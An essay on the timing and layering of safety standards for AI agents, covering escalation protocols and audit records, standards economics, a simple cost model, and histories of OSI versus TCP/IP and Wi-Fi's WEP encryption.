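# When to fix safety standards for AI agents, and at what layer

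## Standards, layers and the cost of fixing them early or late

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it use tools to pursue a goal. It can search the web, write files, send messages and spend money. A standard is a published specification that many parties follow, by agreement, by market habit or because a law requires it. Companies, standards bodies and governments are now drafting standards for agents, and two interfaces matter most for safety: the way an agent passes a decision to a person, and the records it leaves for people who check its work later. Standards writers have to decide when to fix a standard. Nobody knows enough to write it well early on, but if they wait, thousands of systems may already work some other way, and their owners will resist changing them. The writers also have to decide how much to specify, since a rule about the format of a message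 restricts developers far less than a rule about the system that produces it.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a person asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three hotel nights for at most 900 euros. The software around the model passes it the request and a list of tools, including flight search, hotel search and a payment service. The model picks a flight and a hotel that together cost 870 euros. At checkout, the airline adds a baggage fee that brings the total to 930 euros. The fare is non-refundable, and the airline will hold the seat for twenty minutes.

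Here the agent should stop and ask. Its question is the first message of an escalation protocol, the rules and messages an agent uses to stop, hand a decision to a person and receive an answer. A useful question would state the purchase, the amount, the limit it breaks, the time left, that nobody can undo the payment, and what the agent will do if no answer comes. The answer needs to be equally specific, because "yes" could mean yes to this flight at this price or to going over the limit in general. An agent that acts on the broader meaning may go on to book a hotel at twice the price.

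If the person approves, the agent pays, and the transaction leaves records of the original instruction, the question, the approval, the call to the payment service and the airline's receipt. Each is an audit artifact, a record others can use to check what an agent did. Suppose the card statement shows two charges a week later, and the bank wants to know whether its customer authorised both. The agent's vendor, the airline and the payment firm each hold a separate log, and if the logs use different identifiers for the same purchase, matching them takes guesswork. If the approval had carried an identifier that every payment must repeat, the bank could see at once that one approval had led to two payments.

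A vendor can quickly redesign anything inside its own product, but the question and the records pass between firms, so no firm can decide their form alone.

### Interface, mechanism and outcome

An interface standard specifies what passes between two parts (the format, fields and order of messages) but not how each part works inside. For escalation, it might require every question to include the proposed action, the amount, the deadline and whether the action can be reversed. The vendor still decides how the agent works out that it should ask. A mechanism standard specifies how a part works inside. It might require every agent to run a particular risk classifier and stop when the score passes 0.8, or every log to use one named signature algorithm. An outcome standard sets a required result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require that fewer than one purchase in 100,000 goes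 beyond what the owner authorised.

Outcome standards for agents would in practice depend on an interface standard for audit records, because counting outcomes such as unauthorised purchases requires records that several firms can read. This makes them less liberal than they look. Mechanism standards are the easiest to inspect, since a product either contains the required classifier or doesn't, but they tie every firm to one technique, even after someone finds a way to break it.

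Economists have long seen a case for standardising only the interfaces between a system's components. Berg (1988), writing about telecommunications, observed that the components of an interdependent system need interface standards or "gateway technologies" to connect. Simcoe (2013), in *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet*, used data from the two main bodies that write Internet standards to show how modular the network's design is, and argued that modularity helps the Internet avoid decreasing returns in the long run. Engineers can keep improving one module without reworking the rest.

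The border between interface and mechanism is less clear than the definitions suggest. Only an agent that computes a "confidence score" can fill in a field for one, so a choice that seems to concern only format can also constrain the mechanism. A rule that every record must be signed belongs to the interface, but it also fixes a mechanism if it names the signing algorithm. Designers can often keep the two apart by adding a field that identifies the algorithm each record uses.

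### The layers

A layer is a level of a system that uses the level below and serves the level above. In networking, for example, TCP and UDP, two protocols for carrying data between programs, both run on top of the Internet Protocol because they rely on the same service from it. Crawford (2021) points out that a programmer who does not need TCP's guarantees can easily swap one for the other, and that any implementation of a layer works as long as its interfaces with the layers above and below are correct.

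Agents have layers too, though the fit is looser towards the top, where the parts are offices and courts.

| Layer | What it contains | Its part in the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that chooses the next step | Recognises that 930 exceeds 900, or fails to |
| Surrounding software | Code that runs tools, holds passwords and enforces permissions | Blocks payment until an approval arrives; writes the log |
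| Agent protocols | Shared message formats between agents, tools and services | Carry the question, the answer and their identifiers |
| Organisation | Staff, procedures, contracts | Sets spending limits, decides who may answer and how long to keep logs |
| Law | Statutes, regulators, courts | Settles who bears the double charge and which records firms must keep |

The protocol layer is the newest. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine protocols and related pieces of software, including MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. It scores each on discovery, authentication, capability description, negotiation, execution and auditing, but not on handing a decision to a person.

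At the level of law, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, where systems can connect, from regulatory interoperability, where the rules of different countries overlap and agree. A Canadian traveller's agent and a Portuguese hotel's booking system might exchange messages successfully but still have to produce different logs for two governments. The paper also distinguishes hard law, such as statutes and regulations, from soft law, such as codes of conduct, certifications and standards. A voluntary format can therefore be used at the protocol layer for years before a legislature makes it compulsory.

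It matters which layer carries a safeguard, as the engineers who built Internet mail discovered. David Clark, chief protocol architect of the Internet for most of the 1980s, described their experience to the historian James Pelkey in a 1988 interview, published as *Interview of Dave Clark* (Pelkey 2010). The designers had given programmers a reliable transport protocol and assumed that it took care of errors. This seemed true of remote login because users corrected the failures themselves. When a session froze, they logged out and in again, and perhaps never mentioned it. Mail was the first application that ran without a person attending to it in real time. Background programs stored messages and sent them later, and keeping those programs running took, by Clark's loose estimate, ten times as much work. Clark concluded that robustness has to be provided at the level where one wants it.

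The travel agent is like the mail program. A person booking by hand sees the second charge and calls the airline, but when the agent books at three in the morning, nobody is watching. A protocol can guarantee that the question about the 930 euros reaches a phone, but only the organisation or household can ensure that someone awake and authorised to answer has it.

### Why the moment is hard to choose

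The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply if they turned out to be wrong.

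Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks* addresses this dilemma with a well-known picture of when to write standards, in a passage that a blog reposted as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014). The picture shows activity around a new subject over time as two humps, the "two elephants". The first is research, with its papers, meetings and arguments, and the second is billions of dollars of corporate investment. Tanenbaum advises writing standards in the trough between them. A committee that writes during the research hump standardises something it does not yet understand, but if it waits until the investment hump, companies will ignore its standard because they have already paid for other designs. If the humps are close together, the committee may not have enough time to write a standard between them.

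The textbook credits the picture to Clark. On his page at MIT, Clark lists "The Apocalypse of Two Elephants" under oddities, with the comment "I never said that". He doesn't say whether he also rejects the idea. The picture is hard to act on because its axes have no numbers, and an observer can be sure of having been in the trough only after the second hump arrives. For agents, there may be no trough. Du and colleagues found that leading companies and independent developers were already duplicating one another's protocols in 2025, while research questions about identity and discovery were still open.

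In *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, a set of slides shown to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes most Internet protocols, Clark (1992) compared far-off dangers to elephants. He argued that bad things do not happen all at once. Matters get worse slowly and people adjust, so it is hard to assign "the correct degree of fear to distant elephants". Clark's rule was always to ask what will happen if one does nothing. He summarised the security plan of the day as leaving security to the end points and praying. Slow decline explains why standards come late better than the two humps do, because when harm grows by a few per cent a month, there is no moment at which waiting becomes obviously wrong.

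Waiting also does not reliably bring knowledge. *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026) quotes Clark as saying that regulators "came too late to the party with the Internet", and that they still did not know enough to regulate it.

A committee that waits may also keep fewer options open than it expects, because others can settle the matter without it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways in which products come to work together, only one of which needs a committee: users and firms adopt a design one by one, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters and several systems at once. Woods retells Clark's story of an economist friend who told him in 1995 that he had botched the Internet's protocols for routing money. Clark replied that he had never designed any, and the friend said that was his point. Companies such as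 Facebook solved the problem privately and built very large businesses on the solution.

Clark thinks AI is less likely to end up with one dominant product, since one person can use Claude while another uses Gemini. This is plausible for assistants but less so for message formats, because a format's usefulness depends on how many airlines and banks can read it.

#### How a wrong standard stays in place

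The timing of a standard matters because a bad one can be hard to replace. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of compatibility can trap an industry in a standard inferior to an available alternative. They found that this can happen when firms have incomplete information, and they called the result excess inertia. It does not happen when firms have identical preferences and know everything relevant about one another.

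In an invented example, two firms use an old log format. If both move to a better one, each gains 3. A firm that moves alone loses 5, because its records no longer match the other's. If each firm knows these figures for both, one moves because it knows the other will then gain by following. But if each is unsure of the other's gains and puts the chance of being followed at 60 per cent, moving first is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2. Neither firm moves, though both would be better off on the new format. Farrell and Saloner also examined how far communication can overcome this problem. Standards bodies exist partly because firms can use their meetings to find out who would follow.

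Switching to a new standard gets harder over time because the installed base grows, that is, the set of systems already in use that the new standard must work with or replace. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), the switch has to be gradual, and early movers bear a disproportionate share of the cost of temporary incompatibility, which adds to inertia. The paper also describes the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which an industry can switch too eagerly because newcomers do not count the loss to users stranded on the old standard. A hospital that has just fitted all its agents with one approval format would be among those stranded users. Old standards can therefore last too long or be replaced too soon, because the people who decide whether to switch do not bear all the costs of switching or of staying.

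### What makes a protocol succeed

Well-timed standards still fail if nobody adopts them. Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined eight case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a memo from the IETF's oversight board (RFC 5218). They call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and spreads widely, and "wildly successful" if it far outgrows its intended purpose or scale, as the web's protocol HTTP did.

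The most important factors at the start were that a protocol filled a real need and that early adopters gained from it before everyone else joined in. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one Internet address, met both conditions because anyone short of addresses could install it without even asking their service provider. Inter-domain multicast, a method of sending one stream to many receivers across networks, offered early adopters no such gain and never met its design goals. Every router on the path had to support it, so network operators carried costs while most of the benefit went to applications.

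Good design had little effect on protocols' early success. RADIUS, a protocol for checking users' logins, beat the better-designed TACACS+ because its specification and code were open early. Thaler and Aboba remark that many successful protocols would fail the IETF's own review today. Security also mattered little at first, because attackers take an interest in a protocol only after enough people use it. Quality and security begin to matter once a protocol has grown large, and a flawed protocol survives at that stage if it has room for change. The first version of SSH, a system for secure remote login, was open to attackers who placed themselves between the two ends of a connection, and a second version dealt with its technical faults. Security flaws tend to be "deadly" when a protocol also has little room for extension, as in Thaler and Aboba's example of a group of early multiplayer games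 that had no good defence against cheats.

The evidence is weaker than the confident tone of these findings suggests. Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate the factors and describe them as a sampling, so the memo does not show how often a useful, easily deployed protocol fails anyway. The pattern is still worth taking seriously because the IETF prides itself on design quality, yet found that quality had little to do with early adoption.

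Applied to agents, this analysis is discouraging for safety. The incentives resemble those for multicast, because an agent's vendor would pay to build an escalation message or a common log format, while much of the gain would go to users, banks and auditors. Meanwhile, an agent protocol that connects tools quickly but guards them badly could well spread. Thaler and Aboba note that governments can supply the missing incentive, for instance by mandating a mechanism such as particular cryptographic algorithms. The law layer would then provide what the market does not.

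### Testing for "premature" and "late"

Both words are easy to throw at any standard one dislikes. To be of use they need definitions that evidence could contradict.

A standard is premature if people later replace it at high cost, or if it keeps a better design out of use. Being set early or later replaced does not by itself show that a standard was premature, since a first version that gives way smoothly to a second has served its purpose. Stronger evidence would be equipment that owners had to scrap or rebuild, years of having to run old and new systems side by side, or a rival design that engineers had already specified but users could not adopt because of the standard.

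A standard is late if, when it is published, it must be retrofitted to systems that are already doing the harm it addresses. A standard that takes ten years to write is not late if no such harm occurred in that time. The evidence of lateness is a record of the harm from before publication and the cost of making deployed systems comply.

A standard can be both too late and too early. A committee may let harm build up for years, then rush out a remedy that somebody has to replace. A standard can also fail without being early or late, because nobody adopts it. Thaler and Aboba give three signs of this: no mainstream products contain the protocol, nobody has enabled it, or nobody uses it. Every new protocol shows all three signs, so they advise waiting perhaps five to ten years before judging it. For an agent protocol published in 2026, that would be between 2031 and 2036.

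### A simple model of the choice

Some arithmetic shows how timing and layer interact. The numbers below are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Let R be the cost of replacing a standard that turns out wrong. Let p1 be the chance that a design fixed today is wrong, and p2 the smaller chance that a design fixed in three years is wrong. Let h be the harm done in each year without a standard, and C the cost, after those three years, of bringing deployed systems into line. Then:

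- fixing the standard now costs p1 × R;
- waiting three years costs 3h + C + p2 × R.

Suppose p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2, h = 10 and C = 20. A mechanism built deep into many products might have R = 200. Fixing it now costs 0.6 × 200 = 120, while waiting costs 30 + 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 90, so waiting is better. An interface that does not change the products' internals might have R = 40. Fixing it now costs 0.6 × 40 = 24, while waiting costs 30 + 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 58, so fixing it now is better, even though the design is more likely wrong than right.

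The two options cost the same when p1 × R = 3h + C + p2 × R, which gives

R = (3h + C) / (p1 − p2) = 50 / 0.4 = 125.

It is better to fix the standard now below 125 and to wait above it. The top of the fraction is the harm from delay, and the bottom is what we learn by waiting. Changing one number at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Case | R | Fix now | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|---|
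| Interface | 40 | 24 | 58 |
| Mechanism | 200 | 120 | 90 |
| Mechanism, yearly harm of 20 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Mechanism, later chance of error 0.5 | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Mechanism designed for cheap replacement | 100 | 60 | 70 |

The model assumes that the standard stops the harm, but a wrong early design may stop none of it. Adding a 0.6 chance of three more years of harm brings the total for fixing the interface now to 24 + 18 = 42, still less than the 58 for fixing it later. Fixing early keeps the lower total until the chance of error passes about 83 per cent. It would be a poor choice for an escalation format if people approve escalations without reading them, since revising the fields would not reduce that harm.

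Waiting also makes sense only if it reduces the chance of error enough. If three years reduce it only from 0.6 to 0.5, the threshold rises to 500 and even the mechanism is worth fixing at once. Clark's regulators, for example, were late and still uninformed. Learning depends on somebody running trials and publishing the failures during the delay.

The most doubtful assumption is that the interface can be separated from the mechanism. In the 1988 interview, Clark recalled auditing a protocol whose program ran to 66 pages. Six pages implemented the protocol itself, and the rest handled the interfaces to neighbouring layers. Interfaces can therefore be most of the work. If an approval message contains fields that make sense only for one kind of risk classifier, then replacing the classifier means replacing the message in every product that reads it, and R is closer to 200 than 40.

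R also depends on when the replacement happens, since the installed base grows, and on whether it happens at all. If excess inertia keeps firms on the wrong design, R must represent the continuing cost of using it. Designers can reduce R by numbering versions, letting two systems negotiate which version to use, and leaving space for future fields. In the last row of the table, these measures halve the cost of replacing the mechanism, so fixing it now becomes cheaper than waiting. They help only while deployed equipment still tolerates change, which it may not do after handling a single version for years, a condition engineers call ossification.

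## OSI and the Internet protocols

In the late 1970s, two groups of engineers began competing to set the standard for connecting computers of different makes. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) worked on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of protocols in seven layers, and published the plan before most of the protocols existed. Researchers paid by the US Defense Department wrote TCP/IP, the protocols the Internet still runs on, and tested them in working programs as they went. Most of the world's governments backed OSI, but it lost to TCP/IP. Tanenbaum's textbook used the picture of the two elephants to explain why, and OSI has become the usual warning against writing standards too early, although the dates do not fit that lesson well.

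### The quarrel over packets

OSI and the Internet protocols both grew out of a dispute over whether networks should use datagrams or virtual circuits. In a datagram network, each packet carries its destination address and travels independently of the others. In a virtual-circuit network, the two ends first set up a connection, as in a telephone call. The historian Andrew Russell (2013) explains in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* that IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits because they wanted to protect their existing revenues. An international group of researchers, first chaired by Vint Cerf, agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the telephone industry's standards body. The telephone engineers rejected it as too risky and untested.

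Cerf gave up on international committees and joined ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. There he and Bob Kahn developed TCP/IP within a small community of contractors. Many of the others on those committees took their ideas to ISO, which set up the OSI committee in 1977.

Delegates from ten countries attended the OSI committee's first plenary meeting, which opened on 28 February 1978. The chairman, Charles Bachman, wondered that year how ten competing computer firms, ten telephone companies and experts from ten nations could ever agree. On the main question, the computer engineers wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committee included both as options. ISO published the reference model in 1984, and every protocol for its layers had to pass through three stages of drafts before it became a standard.

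### What each side fixed

OSI's seven layers are physical, data link, network, transport, session, presentation and application. For each layer, the committees defined a service for the layer above and the protocols that would provide it, often with more than one option. Two products could both follow OSI and still fail to connect if one used virtual circuits and the other used datagrams.

The Internet Protocol (IP) specifies much less than OSI does. Each packet begins with a short header that includes the IP version, the packet's length, a number identifying the protocol carried inside, and the addresses of the sender and receiver. Routers try to forward the packet but don't guarantee that it arrives. IP doesn't specify what the packet is for or what kind of cable or radio carries it. Engineers compare this design to an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of link at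 the bottom, and one thin protocol at the waist. The inventors of the web and Wi-Fi therefore didn't need anyone to change IP.

| | Internet protocols | OSI |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Datagrams | Datagrams or virtual circuits |
| Transport | TCP, or UDP for programs that need fewer guarantees | Five classes of protocol |
| Address length | 32 bits | 160 bits |
| Above transport | Each application decides | Session, presentation and application layers |

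OSI and the Internet protocols are both interface standards, but they differ in how many interfaces they fix and how many options they allow at each. Even OSI's supporters admitted that its extra layers had drawbacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still recommending OSI when it published *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992), a guide for government buyers. Yet the guide called OSI's three upper layers arbitrary and said they built in inefficiencies and made encryption harder than it needed to be.

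IP's designers also fixed the address length at 32 bits, a choice they would regret. This allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and NIST was already warning in 1992 that they would soon run out. OSI's longer addresses would have avoided the problem.

### Two government mandates

The Defense Department made TCP/IP compulsory for its own packet networks in December 1978 (Postel, 1985) and repeated the order in 1980 and 1982. The first order came ten months after OSI's first meeting and more than five years before its reference model. People often say that TCP/IP spread through running code while governments tried to impose OSI, but that account leaves out these orders.

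The ARPANET, the department's research network, still used an older protocol called NCP. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) gave the network's roughly 200 host computers until 1 January 1983 to switch to TCP/IP. New hosts were to use only TCP/IP. In the meantime, relay machines running both protocols would pass logins, files and mail between hosts that had only one.

Postel worried that the relays might be overloaded. He estimated the load by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, since only such pairs need a relay. If the 200 hosts had split evenly between the two, the estimate would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. Because he expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, his projected load peaked at 85 × 45 = 3,825 in September 1982 and fell to zero by the end of the year. Postel called the figures speculative, but they show why a switch is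 easier if hosts run both protocols for a while, since a host that runs both adds nothing to the relay load.

ARPA could also enforce its deadline. Vint Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalled that his team could disable NCP inside the network and did so twice in 1982 to prove it. According to Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*, the first shutdown lasted one day and the second lasted two. After the actual switch the following January, some sites were down for up to three months.

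Far more governments backed OSI. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015) recounts that almost every government outside the United States opposed the Internet protocols as non-standard American technology. The US government joined them in backing OSI in 1988 with the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a selection from OSI's many options. From 15 August 1990, federal agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought network products for the jobs it covered, at first mainly mail and file transfer.

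This was a much weaker order than ARPA's. The second version, NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), required agencies to buy OSI but let agency heads grant waivers. Agencies could also keep buying other protocols "for the indefinite future", and they did not have to turn off anything they already used. In 1994, Tech Monitor cited unnamed observers who believed that most OSI products bought under the rule had never been unwrapped. That is hearsay, but the sales figures are consistent with it. NIST quoted an official estimate that buyers worldwide spent $1.2 billion on TCP/IP products in 1991, the first full year of the mandate, and $550 million on OSI.

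The use of TCP/IP kept expanding regardless, according to *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, 1994), and a federal panel then looked into why. The panel concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (Federal Register, 1994). In May 1995 the government dropped the requirement. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) allowed agencies to choose any open, voluntary standard, including those of the IETF.

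### Why TCP/IP won

Better engineering is an unlikely explanation, at least for the middle layers. A National Research Council committee compared TCP with TP-4, its closest OSI counterpart, which was partly derived from TCP, in *Transport protocols for Department of Defense data networks* (1985). The committee found the two functionally equivalent, with similar security, and was confident that TP-4 would meet military needs. The Defense Department accepted the advice to eventually move towards OSI.

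When two protocols do the same job, people have good reason to pick the one that reaches more people. The Internet engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, thought TCP/IP's head start mattered a great deal and that Russell had dwelt too much on committees. In July 1990, weeks before GOSIP became compulsory, FOPG (1990) predicted in its draft plan for the transition to OSI that OSI would not displace TCP/IP, citing TCP/IP's installed base and pieces OSI still lacked, including routing between separately run networks and a directory service.

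Those pieces were missing partly because of how the committees worked. Russell blames OSI's openness. Any interested party could take part, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully played the other delegates off against one another. Delegates even argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Dave Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, adds that OSI required unanimity, whereas the Internet's engineers needed only strong agreement and could work around a dissenting minority. He writes that OSI took "the union of everyone's wish list", while the Internet took the intersection.

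Crocker was on the Internet side, so he may contrast the two too much in its favour. Another contributor to the same discussion summarises Russell's later book as giving a less heroic explanation, that the Internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. Crocker replies that a single funder did not mean a single decision-maker, and that everyday choices still needed agreement among very independent people. Both can be right, because a funder who stays out of most arguments can still settle the few that would otherwise drag on for years.

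Price mattered too. Companies had to buy OSI's specifications from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, while the Internet's were free to anyone. TCP/IP also came with Berkeley Unix, a version of the Unix operating system widely used in universities. An IBM engineer in France told Russell that OSI was more complete and more elaborate, but that a computing director would naturally take what was free and ready to load. It was free because the US federal government had funded Berkeley Unix, and ARPA had subsidised the work of putting TCP/IP into it.

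One participant in the *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* discussion thinks the pressure to switch came from the military's decision to use TCP for its operational networks, and that the transition probably would not have happened without that decision. He considers the cost of writing TCP software insignificant compared with the cost of changing all the applications that had to use it.

These explanations are hard to separate, because one led to the next. Defense money paid for the code, free code helped bring in users, and those users gave TCP/IP its head start. Mandates alone cannot have decided the contest, since OSI had more of them. But ARPA's mandate applied to a small network whose operators depended on ARPA for their connection, and working software already existed, while GOSIP applied to thousands of buyers who already had something that worked.

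### "Rough consensus and running code"

The Internet engineers' best-known account of their method dates from July 1992, nine years after the compulsory switch to TCP/IP. Clark wrote in slides he showed the IETF that month: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." In *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, Russell (2006) reads the line as a summary of the engineers' political as well as technical values. It is less reliable as a history of how TCP/IP spread, because the Defense Department ordered the switch, and such an order is fairly close to the kind of authority Clark said the engineers rejected.

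Clark himself was wary of claiming victory. In his slides, the text of which survives in Bmann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code*, he calls OSI the "standards elephant of yesterday" and places today's "right here", in the room. He also writes that a growing standards body must choose between an open process, which lets everyone be heard, and a closed one, which makes progress, and between a quick process, which keeps up with events, and a slow one, which leaves time to think.

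The same meeting tested the method. With IP addresses running short, the Internet Activities Board, a small senior group, favoured replacing IP with CLNP, OSI's datagram protocol. The engineers revolted. Russell takes this as proof that they would not accept any idea from OSI. In *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that reading a gross mischaracterisation. He thought CLNP had a reasonable chance against the other candidates until the board picked it before the community had finished evaluating them. By his account, the quarrel was more about who had the right to decide than about which protocol to choose.

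The engineers instead designed a new version of IP, IPv6, and defined it in 1996. Russell puts its share of Internet traffic in 2013 at about 1 per cent. Nobody can say whether CLNP would have spread faster, but it was already running on part of the Internet in 1992.

### What survived

Two parts of OSI are still in daily use. X.509, first published in 1988, is a format for digital certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. A browser checks one whenever it opens a secure website. IS-IS is a routing protocol used by many large Internet providers. Routers share lists of their neighbours, so that each can build the same map of the network and work out the shortest paths. Neither X.509 nor IS-IS owes its survival to GOSIP, since a NIST guide listed IS-IS and the directory services to which X.509 belongs among protocols that GOSIP might add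 later.

X.509 and IS-IS could both work without the rest of OSI. X.509 was meant for a worldwide directory of people and organisations that nobody ever built, but a computer can check a certificate's signature without consulting any directory. IS-IS messages travel directly over the link between two routers, so they need neither IP nor CLNP. In 1990 Ross Callon, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, specified how IS-IS could handle IP routes as well as OSI ones.

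Being separable from the rest of OSI was not enough for a protocol to succeed, though. Vendors also worked on running OSI's mail system, X.400, over TCP/IP, and it could do more than Internet mail. But the Internet already had mail that worked, and X.400 was awkward because each address had to name the carrier. Crocker recalls that some people's business cards listed several very long addresses that differed only in that field. X.509 had no established rival when browser makers needed certificates for secure web pages in the mid-1990s. IS-IS had one, the IETF's OSPF, but a provider can choose its internal routing protocol without its neighbours' agreement.

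Both standards could also be extended. The third version of X.509, from 1996, added extension fields, one of which now holds the website's domain name. IS-IS messages consist of labelled entries, and routers ignore entries whose labels they do not recognise, so engineers could add IPv6 later. Two surviving standards are too few to establish a rule, but they fit what Thaler and Aboba found in other cases, where early adopters benefited without waiting for everyone else and the design could be extended.

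### Too early or too late?

OSI's committees specified a great deal before anyone had tried it, which was too early to learn from use. But TCP/IP's backers settled on a standard even earlier, so early standardization does not by itself explain OSI's failure. The Defense Department ordered the use of TCP/IP in 1978, while OSI's TP-4 reached the draft-standard stage only in September 1983. OSI came too late to win users from TCP/IP, as its own supporters feared by 1989. Brian Carpenter, one of its advocates, gave a talk that year called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

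By the earlier test, most of OSI was not premature, because hardly anyone depended on it. IP's 32-bit address fits the definition of premature far better, since networks have had to run IPv4 and IPv6 side by side for decades. The thin waist kept most of the Internet easy to change but made its few fixed fields very hard to alter. In 1982, ARPA had about 200 hosts to convert and could cut off any that refused. Ten years later, by NIST's count, the Internet joined about a million computers on 5,000 networks, and no one could have switched off IPv4.

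Security was the most serious omission. Nothing in an ordinary IP packet proves that it came from the address written on it. OSI would not have filled the gap in time, since NIST found both sets of protocols deficient in 1992 and thought OSI's remedies were still several years away. The thin waist did let engineers add encryption between the two ends later without changing IP. Forged addresses were harder to stop, because the best place to filter them is the network they come from. The operator of that network pays for the filtering, but other networks get most of the benefit, so many operators did not do it.

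## Encryption in Wi-Fi and on the web: WEP and TLS

IP packets have no built-in protection, so engineers who wanted encryption had to add it at another layer. The committee behind Wi-Fi added it below IP, on the radio link between a laptop and an access point, the box that connects wireless devices to a wired network. Netscape, which made an early web browser, added it above IP in a protocol that later became Transport Layer Security (TLS). The Wi-Fi committee wrote a single cipher into its standard, while TLS lets the two ends agree on a cipher each time they connect. Both used the RC4 cipher for years, and replacing it was far harder in Wi-Fi than on the web.

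### WEP

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the first Wi-Fi standard, 802.11, in 1997. Its encryption scheme, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), was meant to make a radio link about as private as a cable. Every device on the network used the same secret key, which was at first only 40 bits long, a length American export rules allowed at the time.

RC4 is a stream cipher. It turns a key into a long run of random-looking bits called the keystream. The sender combines each bit of the message with one bit of the keystream, and the receiver generates the same keystream to reverse the step. A keystream is safe to use only once. If two messages share one, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted messages to cancel out the keystream, and can then read one message by guessing the text of the other.

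WEP therefore needed a new keystream for every packet, although the secret key rarely changed. The sender joined a 24-bit number to the key before running RC4, and sent that number unencrypted so that the receiver could generate the same keystream. In a note for a university course, Wyatt (2004) pointed out that attackers can use the visible number to see which packets share a keystream.

Twenty-four bits allow 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different numbers. An access point that sends 1,000 packets a second uses them all in 4 hours and 40 minutes and then has to repeat itself. If it picks the numbers at random, the first repeat comes much sooner, because each new packet can match any earlier one. With N possible numbers, the chance of no repeat among n packets is about e^(−n²/2N). Setting this to one half gives

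n = √(2N ln 2) = √(2 × 16,777,216 × 0.693) ≈ 4,800.

The same access point sends 4,800 packets in five seconds. A longer secret key doesn't help, because it leaves the supply of packet numbers unchanged. Jesse Walker made that argument in October 2000 in "Unsafe at any key size". His paper is the earliest entry in the chronology of attacks that Kargl compiled the following year in *Wireless (In-)Security*.

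In 2001, *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, described several more flaws and traced them to the way WEP's designers had used standard cryptographic parts. The checksum, for example, could catch accidental radio errors, but it involved no secret, so an attacker could alter an encrypted packet and adjust the checksum to match. That August, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir showed that certain packet numbers made RC4 leak information about the secret key, so an eavesdropper who collected enough packets could work out the key. Free software for doing this appeared the same month, according to Kargl's chronology. The public notice *Security of the WEP algorithm*, by Borisov and colleagues, advised people not to rely on WEP.

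The committee would probably have made these mistakes even if it had waited a few years. Cryptographers had known for decades not to reuse a keystream, and Wyatt remarked that one wouldn't think a paper still needed to explain it. Netscape's protocol was already using RC4 without reusing a keystream before 1997. The committee lacked reviewers who knew how to attack such a design.

WEP's mistakes were hard to correct because its cipher was fixed. Many network cards computed RC4 in a chip, and the packet header had a single bit to show whether WEP was on, with no field for naming another cipher.

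### Repairing Wi-Fi

In 2003 the Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group, began certifying products for a stopgap called Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). Its designers wanted it to run on equipment people already owned, so they kept RC4 but changed how it was used. WPA creates a new key for each packet and numbers packets with a 48-bit counter, which would take about 8,900 years to run out at 1,000 packets a second. The old cards' processors were too slow for a strong check against tampering, so the designers knowingly chose a weak one. To make up for it, they required an access point to shut down for a minute if it detected two forged packets within a minute. Attackers could exploit this rule to keep a network offline.

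The IEEE finished the full repair, 802.11i, in June 2004. The standard replaced RC4 with AES, a stronger cipher that many older cards could not run. It also added the cipher negotiation that WEP had lacked. An access point announces which ciphers it accepts, and the device picks one.

WEP was premature by the earlier test, since owners had to replace equipment and run old and new systems side by side for years. The delay did harm. From 2005, thieves copied at least 45 million payment card numbers from TJX, an American retailer. Canadian investigators concluded that the thieves had probably got in through shops' wireless networks, which still used WEP. The card industry gave shops until June 2010 to stop using WEP, nine years after attacks on it became public.

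One part of Wi-Fi security was much easier to change. In 2001 the IEEE published 802.1X, a standard for checking who may join a network. It was built around the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP), which engineers had designed in the 1990s for dial-up connections. EAP defines four kinds of message: request, response, success and failure. Each request carries a number that identifies the authentication method, and a device that doesn't support that method can propose another. The access point doesn't need to implement the method, because it only passes these messages to a separate server and lets the device in if the server signals success.

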